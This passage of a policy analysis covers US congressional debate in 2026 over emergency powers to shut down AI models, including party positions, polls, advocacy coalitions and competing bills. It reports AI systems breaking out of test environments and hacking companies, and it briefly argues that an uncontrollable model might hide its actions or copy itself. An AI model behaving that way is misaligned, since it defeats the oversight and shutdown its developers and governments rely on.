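In an opinion article that Hashim and colleagues summarize, Moran also argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, suggests why this argument might persuade some of his colleagues. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. A Republican candidate could therefore propose a different AI policy without opposing a view that most of the party's voters firmly hold.

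Hawley shows the clearest distrust of large technology companies. He chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30 about attacks by AI agents, and argued that agents are products whose makers should be responsible if they build them recklessly and cause significant harm. His examples were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank whose customers could not get their money. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He also wanted to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users that deploy agents to commit crimes.

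Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, saw a problem with the criminal part. Hacking laws often require prosecutors to prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote for human offenders, but an AI agent might break into a system that neither its developer nor its user meant to attack. Ohm thought civil liability was more adaptable and encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

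A lawsuit compensates people after an injury, while an emergency order could stop a model that is still causing harm. A developer that expects to pay for the damage also has a stronger reason to shut its model down without an order. Hawley's argument therefore fits well with emergency-stop authority, but he has not sponsored a bill that would create it. He also did not speak for the other Republicans at the hearing. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody of Florida asked about AI-powered fraud, harm to children and incident reporting.

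Maloy, SAFE's only Republican sponsor, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. She also values an outside check on their work and says Utah and other states could still set their own safeguards under the bill, according to Sara Jacobs's office. Conservatives often argue for state authority, though Obernolte's July bill would have restricted it.

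The argument about protecting families comes mainly from outside Congress. In November 2025 Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained that Trump's main AI adviser represented Big Tech and had interests at odds with those of the president's voters. He wanted the president to listen to "the pro-family and child-safety movement, religious Americans, and workers", according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The argument may make Republican members more willing to regulate AI companies in general. It is less relevant to emergency orders, because the harms that most worry family groups, such as a chatbot's effect on a child, would rarely justify shutting down a frontier model. Neither Moran nor Maloy used the argument in their announcements.

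### What Democratic supporters emphasize

Democratic supporters more often begin with the companies' conduct. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said when she announced SAFE. She complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Trahan also objects to letting companies "grade their own homework."

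Companies' incentives come closest to explaining why the government should have the final decision. A company that shuts down its main model loses revenue immediately and may lose customers for good, but other people would suffer much of the harm if it left a dangerous model running. The company therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence than the public would want. The same incentive could lead it to interpret an ambiguous warning too favorably, even if no one acts in bad faith.

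However, a company usually understands its model better than an agency does, and officials have their own incentives. Anthropic and many security experts thought the government had overreacted in June. Democrats have shown that a company should not be the only judge of its own model, but not that a cabinet secretary would be a better one. Whether one would be depends on the evidence and hearings each bill requires.

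Public safety is the second part of the Democratic case. Jacobs says unchecked AI threatens critical infrastructure and national security, among other things, and Beyer says recent incidents and expert warnings show that legislation is urgent. Lieu argued that Congress should pass the Kill Switch Act in 2026 because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights, were already hacking companies without permission, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). After the Hugging Face intrusion, Trahan warned that it could be the first in a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

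Trahan also connects the stop power with accountability. She says voters are asking who is responsible when an AI agent injures someone without being told to, and whether their own jobs will last another five years. An emergency order would not resolve either question. She sees preventing disasters as a starting point and expects Congress to go further.

Her revised FRONTIER Act already does. She says it would give independent evaluators access inside the largest laboratories, require reports of near misses, and let the government order corrective actions or pause models "when a developer fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". The July version required an imminent catastrophic risk. If the revised text follows her description, the government could pause a model because its developer's precautions were inadequate, even if no disaster was close. The power would then partly serve to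 enforce safety requirements, and Republicans who accepted it for emergencies might not accept that use.

The parties still differ only in emphasis. Maloy and Trahan both raise concerns about companies evaluating themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal signed a letter calling industry-led evaluations "not enough". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat at Hawley's September hearing, said that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments that might prove "empty declarations".

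### Whether a narrow power is easier to accept

The parties may cooperate partly because each gives up less with an emergency stop than with the alternatives. A licensing system such as MONITOR's would affect every new advanced model, and a general pause would affect every developer, while an emergency order would affect only one. Republicans could support the authority and still oppose government approval of ordinary releases. Democrats would get a binding power over companies they distrust, though not the safety standards many of them want.

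Trahan's account supports this. She writes that strong safety and transparency requirements like those in the July FRONTIER Act "once felt like the best we could hope for" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and she now calls those requirements "table stakes". Her revised bill is broader than the July version, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. The calls in Congress for a pause that Newsweek describes come from Senators Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat.

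The sponsor counts only partly fit the explanation. MONITOR, which would require a license, has no Republican sponsors. But SAFE, which would let the government block releases and limit the growth of AI capabilities, has as many as the much narrower Kill Switch Act had when it was introduced. The July FRONTIER Act imposes more routine duties on developers than the Kill Switch Act, and it has three Republican sponsors. Two Republican senators also backed a pre-release block in 2024. With numbers this small, one member's views or friendships can change the whole pattern.

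FRONTIER's treatment of state laws may also explain some of its Republican support. The July version would have overridden some state laws, which gave Republicans who wanted a single national standard a reason to sponsor it unrelated to emergency orders. The revised bill would not override any, so Obernolte's absence from it could reflect the broader federal power, the loss of preemption, or both.

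The explanation also depends on members seeing the power as narrow. Orders would be rare, but one could be the most forceful action the government ever took against an AI company. That is better than constant audits for a Republican worried mainly about paperwork, but it may be worse for one worried about an official closing a business over its politics, since an audit does not cut off a company's customers. The Kill Switch Act's loose definition of loss of control makes the worry about political closures harder to dismiss. Narrowness probably helps explain why members with different aims can share a bill, though it has not yet attracted many others.

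### The warnings of September 2026

AI safety became a much larger issue in Congress in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and published a widely shared warning that AI could end the world if it grew out of control. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly raised concerns that their companies' products threatened human existence.

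On September 12 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI laboratory said they supported a coordinated slowdown by the industry, and more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement endorsing one. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported these events in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* for *The Wall Street Journal*, along with a dispute over Coxon's motives. David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that Republicans regard as hostile to the industry, while Coxon said the decision to speak out was independent. Such coordination would not show that the warning was wrong, but the accusation gave Republicans a partisan reason to discount it.

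Within days, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill. Solender's link to the bill leads to S. 2938, the testing bill they had introduced a year earlier. The senators wrote that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites and systems had removed any doubt about the damage such agents could do. They added, "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer."

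Their letter therefore relied on past events rather than predictions of extinction. That was probably a better way to persuade senators who found Coxon's warning far-fetched. But S. 2938 would not have let the government stop the agents described in the letter.

Solender reported that the employees' warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bipartisan proposals, including the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Lieu was promoting his bill publicly and privately urging Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus planned to begin work on a federal framework. Beyer was leading a bipartisan push in the House under the slogan "We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike," which appeared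 in a 2026 Common Dreams headline.

The warnings may have helped the emergency-stop bills by making them look moderate. In July, a power to shut down a company's model was among the stronger proposals in Congress. By mid-September, the heads of the leading laboratories were endorsing something that would affect the whole industry. The change could also hurt a bill limited to emergencies, because members who believed the warnings had reason to ask for more. The autumn proposals did, and only one has a Republican sponsor.

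Solender sees grounds for optimism in the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed with votes from both parties in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The president and the leaders who controlled both chambers supported those laws. But in September 2026, Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson were resisting new AI rules.

### The groups behind the bills

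Five advocacy groups backed the Kill Switch Act when it was introduced: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. All five work mainly on AI or extreme risks from technology.

A larger coalition wrote to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer on September 16. Twenty organizations and five individuals signed the letter, which ARI (2026) published. The organizations include AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group with a different reason to distrust the industry, also signed. The individuals include Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and testified at Hawley's hearing two weeks later.

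The signatories described the dangers of the most advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". They asked that any federal law do the following:

- let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards
- require independent evaluations and audits, with more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them
- set a minimum level of protection and let states add to it

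The signatories called these measures the minimum they would expect. Emergency-stop authority is not among them, although three of the five groups that endorsed the Kill Switch Act signed the letter. "Enforceable" standards might include a power to suspend a model that failed them, but the signatories did not ask for one by name. Judging from the letter, much of the coalition sees an emergency stop as a useful addition to regular oversight but would not accept it as a substitute. That could matter in a negotiation if Republicans prefer the emergency power because it comes without standards and audits.

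Advocates have also spent money to win over conservatives. On July 17, six days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. The size of the campaign suggests that the group thought Republican voters or officials could be persuaded but did not yet support its position. It also gives opponents some basis for arguing that organized advocacy produced part of the Republican interest. However, Moran was working on the issue before the announcement, since the text of his incident-reporting bill dates from June.

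### What the public supports

Polls show broad support for AI safety rules in both parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Vanderbilt University poll found slightly more support for regulation among Republicans than among Democrats (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). A Fox News poll also found only a small difference between the parties (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 2026).

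| Poll | Date and sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17 to March 20, 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Majority | Majority |
| Vanderbilt, in Axios | Published March 5, 2026; Americans nationwide | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Fox News | May 15 to 18, 2026; voters | Give priority to protecting the public interest | 83% | 77% |
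| *Trump and AI* | September 15 to 16, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Prioritize safety over innovation | 80% | 73% |

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. This is stronger evidence of support than answers to a general question about regulation, because the wording mentions a drawback. The poll also found that 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

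An AP-NORC poll from September found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About the same share wanted it to protect workers. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Concern about the speed of development crossed party lines, but few people thought either party was better at handling AI. Neither party can yet count on the issue to win votes, so members of both have a reason to seek support on it.

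Many people also want AI development to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was moving too fast. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A poll published in the week of December 4 by Transformer, the publication that Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown would apply to many companies at once, so someone could support it and still dislike letting an official shut down one company's product.

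The polling result closest to the bills' subject comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a Washington group that publishes polling in support of AI regulation. Lieu's office cites AIPI's finding that 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office's announcement does not give the poll's date, sample size or exact question. The finding concerns whether companies must be able to shut down their models, and voters who support that requirement could still want the companies to control the shutdown.

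In another AIPI poll, 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies could release them widely, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. That review would intrude more on ordinary business than an emergency stop, so most Republican voters seem willing to accept more than a narrow power, and to go further than nearly all their representatives have. AIPI's *New Polling* reports a separate poll of voters in states with competitive Senate races, in which 81% preferred guardrails on AI and 6% preferred no regulation, though a choice between those two options will usually produce a lopsided answer.

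None of these findings measures support for letting a federal official order a company to shut down a model. People's views on that could differ because they would have to trust the government as well as distrust the company. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, little changed since 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which a majority (57%) were confident. They may have been thinking of the administration then in office, so their answer could change under a Democratic president.

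A fairer poll would ask about an actual choice, such as whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should be able to order a company to shut down an AI model after it causes a serious incident, even if businesses and hospitals lose access to it. Half the respondents could get the same question with the company making the decision. The difference between the two groups would show how much support rises or falls when the federal government decides instead.

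The Quinnipiac poll also suggests that voters may have a different danger in mind from the one in the Kill Switch Act, which is mostly about AI systems that misbehave. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so.

Trahan reads the November elections as a demand for federal action. She notes that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose limits in all but one. She also cites exit polls showing that AI and data centers were a major factor in votes for Congress. But voters may support local limits because of electricity prices, water or noise as much as fear of a model going out of control. The results give members of both parties a reason to be seen acting on AI, but a member could satisfy many of those voters without supporting an emergency stop.

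## Why that support has not produced a law

The emergency-stop bills have lacked the backing of the leaders whose support a bill usually needs to become law. Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls what the House votes on, argued in September that AI companies could regulate themselves. President Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, called the danger a hoax. Senate Majority Leader John Thune wanted a law, but he was negotiating a different bill, and those talks stalled before anyone published a text.

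### Divisions within the parties

In comments reported in *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026), Republican senators disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. John Thune of South Dakota said in September that "the threats are real". He welcomed the voluntary accord that Trump and technology executives signed on September 29 but still hoped to "codify" some protections. John Hoeven of North Dakota wanted "the strength of statute and law and regulation", as in any other industry. Rick Scott of Florida thought the companies ultimately had to do the right thing themselves, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin doubted that Congress would find the right solution.

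Some Republicans distrusted the companies but did not want to give the government more power over them. John Kennedy of Louisiana told reporters that he trusted the leading laboratories "like a rest-stop bathroom". Yet his own bill would require a kill switch that companies control, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Like the Kill Switch Act, the bill would require a company to be able to shut its model down, but it omits that act's provision for officials to order a shutdown.

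Democrats generally favor heavier regulation than Republicans, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Among Senate Democrats, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was negotiating with Thune, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, stayed out of those talks and opposed a light-touch approach. House Democrats rejected Obernolte and Trahan's June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). But by September their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

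Counting the members who want some kind of AI law would overstate the support for any particular bill. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

### The case against a new law

On September 14, Trump wrote on social media that fears of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity were a hoax, and that China's president had just promised not to stand in AI's way. In the same post, which Solender linked to, he predicted that AI and data centers would drive more economic growth than oil or the internet. In another post, quoted by Roll Call, he argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and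 REGULATORY power over these companies".

The June export controls partly support his claim about existing power, though they mainly covered foreign access and their legal basis is doubtful. Much of the case for the bills would also remain even if the hoax argument were right. A member could think human extinction absurd and still want someone to be able to stop an AI agent that was attacking hospitals.

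Johnson put more weight on competition. On September 15, he said that companies "can self-police" and that the government did not need to tell them to slow down. He warned that the United States would lose its edge over China if there were a moratorium on AI development. Two days earlier, he had told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

Johnson's warning about a moratorium is a better argument against a general pause than against an emergency order, which applies to only one developer. Still, the June controls kept one of the country's most capable models from the public for more than two weeks, and under a loose trigger such as the Kill Switch Act's, officials could issue orders often. Investors might also hesitate if they thought an order could suddenly take a product off the market. The more often officials used the power, the more it would slow American companies,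 so a tighter trigger would address much of Johnson's concern.

Erin Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, said in a July announcement from Rep. Trahan's office that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and that the country needed both to stay ahead of its adversaries. She pointed to that week's news of an American AI system breaking out of its developer's test environment. Her argument is most persuasive for accidents that would set the industry back, for example by making hospitals and banks afraid to use American models.

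Johnson also objected on practical grounds, saying that the technology changes quickly and members struggle to agree. Rick Scott listed things Congress had failed to do, such as passing a budget, then asked reporters, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News as *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). An emergency power should stay current longer than detailed technical standards, because it defines when an agency may act and leaves the technical judgment for later. But the bills' computing thresholds could still go out of date.

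Supporters found it harder to accept the administration's trust in the companies. When a reporter asked Trump why technology leaders should regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quoted that answer alongside a Senate speech by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. Schatz argued that the companies were heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) and would put the share price first. Kennedy, a Republican, made the same point about IPOs.

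### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The most likely route to a law in 2026 was through the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wrote a bill with Thune and Klobuchar, building on one that those two had gotten through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz scheduled a markup, a session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, for before the August recess. He then canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

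*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

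Senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Courts usually enforce a duty of care after someone has been harmed, whereas a Secretary who could ask for this proof might find a weakness before an accident.

As Reuters described it, the draft would allow a model to be blocked before release but would include no separate power to stop one already in use. Cruz wrote that the three senators were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the bill covered only those risks, it would be closer to Romney's 2024 bill than to the Kill Switch Act and might not have helped against AI agents breaking into company networks. So even a successful negotiation might not have produced an emergency-stop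 law.

The negotiators' main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test them. Cantwell, who was outside the talks, wanted independent testing and strong federal standards. The choice of tester would largely determine how useful the power to block a release was. If developers ran all the tests themselves, an official who wanted to stop a release would have to rely on the company's own results, and a company that had tested for few problems would have produced little evidence for blocking it.

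The talks went from promising to stalled in less than three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell had made her concerns public, though the bill remained the most likely vehicle for action that year. By September 15, Thune was unsure the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not see a solution that was ready for a vote.

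On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed to Everett and Gold that the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The committee would not act before the election, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the next Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

The House was no more likely to act. A group of Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess lasting until early November so that members could pass AI safeguards first, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). They conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the recess.

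### The AI Safety Board bill

On the day the standstill became public, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz's objection blocked the bill.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". Schatz cosponsored it, and Andy Kim of New Jersey spoke in its favor.

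Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He warned Congress against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

Cruz had a fair point about haste, because the bill did not yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to pass it without amendments. But his own talks had been private, and he had not published a draft for other senators to examine. His objection shows that one influential chairman opposed the bill, but not how many senators would have voted for it.

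### Preemption

Cruz's demand about state laws is many Republicans' main condition for a federal AI law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that overrode state laws before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that she was moved by the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in hacking. Each needed a partner from the other party, Obernolte to get preemption and Trahan to get federal safety rules.

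Their June draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could override several laws that impose duties on developers, including three aimed at frontier developers. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recorded objections from critics in civil society, AI safety groups and labor. In a news report carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

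The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. Rep. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would override state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, and would leave states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. This satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that later praised the bill. In September Roll Call still described the bill as overriding state laws on AI development for three years, which matches the June draft rather than the revised one.

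The narrower clause did less for people worried about catastrophic risk. Hashim lists three state frontier AI laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, among those that FRONTIER would override. A state could lose its rules on the most dangerous models while still keeping its rules on chatbots for children. Trahan could reply that the federal rules would cover every state, including the many with no frontier law.

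Not all Republicans want preemption either, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 and Maloy's defense of state safeguards suggest. Some conservatives object to federal control of state policy on any subject, so a sponsor who adds a preemption clause to please Cruz may lose votes in both parties.

The December proposals dropped preemption of state laws. Trahan's revised bill, SAFE and MONITOR would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. This makes the bills easier for Democrats to support but removes what Obernolte and Cruz had wanted in return for federal regulation.

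The argument for a single decision-maker is reasonable for an emergency stop in particular, because a developer usually serves the same model to every state. Complying would be hard if one state ordered a shutdown while another state's hospitals depended on the model. But state officials might be the only ones willing to act when a president calls the danger a hoax. Congress could limit the conflict by making federal emergency orders binding everywhere and leaving state rules on audits and reporting in place.

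### How an emergency power becomes part of a larger bill

A power to stop a model gives each party something, but it doesn't settle their dispute over AI legislation. Companies and many Republicans want relief from state laws, while many Democrats want standards and outside tests. Members who expect Congress to pass only one major AI law in the coming years also have reason to hold out for a bill that includes their own priority.

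According to DLA Piper, Obernolte and Trahan expanded the June draft with provisions from several bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblower protection and data center energy use. One of those bills would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law. Each addition could attract that bill's supporters but also its opponents, and a dispute over one clause could hold up all the others.

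Some of the provisions bundled with a stop power are there for a better reason than bargaining. An agency needs incident reports and outside assessments to use the power well. A bill with only the stop power would be easier to understand and perhaps easier to pass, but the official in charge might have to rely on news reports to know when to stop a model.

The Kill Switch Act is a partial test of whether a smaller bill does better. It is far shorter than the June draft and includes reporting and investigative powers, but no committee is known to have voted on it. Preemption therefore cannot fully explain the delay. The lack of support from Republican leaders affected both bills.

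### What the companies want

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all called for more government oversight, according to ABC News. That weakened the usual argument that regulation would ruin an industry by imposing rules it didn't want. But Trump treated the calls as suspicious, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them.

A company can call for oversight in general and still oppose each particular bill. In June, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases, but the draft bill it was circulating by October made that power difficult to use. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking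 order might harm the developer, users and the public.

| | July FRONTIER Act | Senate draft in September | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | The government | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| What can be stopped | Development, release or internal use | Release | Release or use |
| The court's part | Developer can sue after a final order | Company can challenge a block | Court must approve before anything stops |
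| Effect on state law | Overrides state rules on frontier AI safety | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides state frontier AI laws and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

In an emergency, it matters that FRONTIER stops the model before the dispute is argued, while Anthropic's draft could let it keep running during the argument. Federal judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours, so a court's involvement need not be slow, and a judge would be harder to use against a company for political reasons than a cabinet secretary. But Commerce would need its evidence ready on the first day, when it would probably know least.

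Hashim collected the objections to the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noted that it would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves, without federal standards or licenses, and predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI evaluation, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

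The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. That fear was understandable after June, but it does not explain the self-certified auditors, who would protect a company from scrutiny as well as from an arbitrary official. Hashim did say the draft improved on FRONTIER in some areas, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

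Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

On September 14, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI remained the company most supportive of the Senate talks. No text was public then, so OpenAI was backing a negotiation whose outcome could still change a great deal. The terms Reuters had reported included a real benefit for large developers, one national rule in place of many state ones, and a power that could stop their products. OpenAI's support does not show which of the two it valued more, or that it would accept a bill like the Kill Switch Act, which offers developers less.

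### Those who want more than a stop

Some members think an emergency stop is too weak. Bernie Sanders wants a pause on AI development. On September 15 he spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly, a Washington conference where Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, also spoke. Trahan told the conference that her bill should "just be the start".

Advocates of a pause argue that an emergency stop would come too late for the danger that most worries its supporters. A stop works only if officials notice the problem and the developer can still switch the model off. A model that could defeat its developer's controls might also hide its actions or copy itself elsewhere. On this view, the government should keep companies from building such a system until they know how to control it, because one failed shutdown could have irreversible consequences.

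A pause has its own problems. Someone has to define which work must stop and check that it has, including at companies abroad, and Johnson's argument about China applies fully to a pause. It would also impose costs on companies whose models had done nothing wrong. But a pause and an emergency stop are compatible, since a government that paused the largest training runs might still need to shut down an existing model. A senator who prefers a pause doesn't need to vote against the Kill Switch Act, unless passing it would make colleagues think they had dealt with the problem.

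That worry affects negotiations over every limited bill. Hashim warned that Anthropic's draft could forestall stronger regulation later, and advocates could say the same of a stop power passed without safety standards. If they opposed it for that reason, they would give up partial protection now for a chance at better protection later, and a serious incident could happen first. Warner said "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and thought Congress might need such an incident before it acted.

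### The November election and the next Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), published the next day, cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. The new members do not take office until January, so Republicans still controlled both chambers in early December.

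The lame-duck session left little room for an AI bill. Senators had to fund the government and pass the annual defense bill, the farm bill and a renewal of a surveillance law. Nichols listed AI guardrails separately, among the things they might get to. Schatz had wanted Congress to take up AI during the session, but Kennedy had predicted in September that a broad AI bill would probably be impossible even in the lame-duck session.

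The election also changed what each side could gain by waiting. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) expected the result to upend Republican plans to override state AI laws. Democrats would control both chambers in a few weeks, so they had little reason to accept preemption in December in exchange for rules they might pass without it in the spring. Republicans who wanted preemption had more reason to compromise quickly, but they had less to offer.

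Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Returning sponsors of the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act will then have to reintroduce them under new numbers, restart the committee process, and collect cosponsors again. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, one month before that deadline. Its practical use, like that of the SAFE discussion draft, is to give the new majority a text to start from.

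The people who run the process will also change. Bracy (2026) notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats will take over the committees and their subpoena powers. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and Cantwell, who criticized his talks without taking part in them, would be next in line for it.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after the election, predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. Hashim expected the bill to include tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Early counts suggested that Democrats might hold as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Thune, Hoeven and Hawley have said that Congress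 should act, but none has endorsed approval before release.

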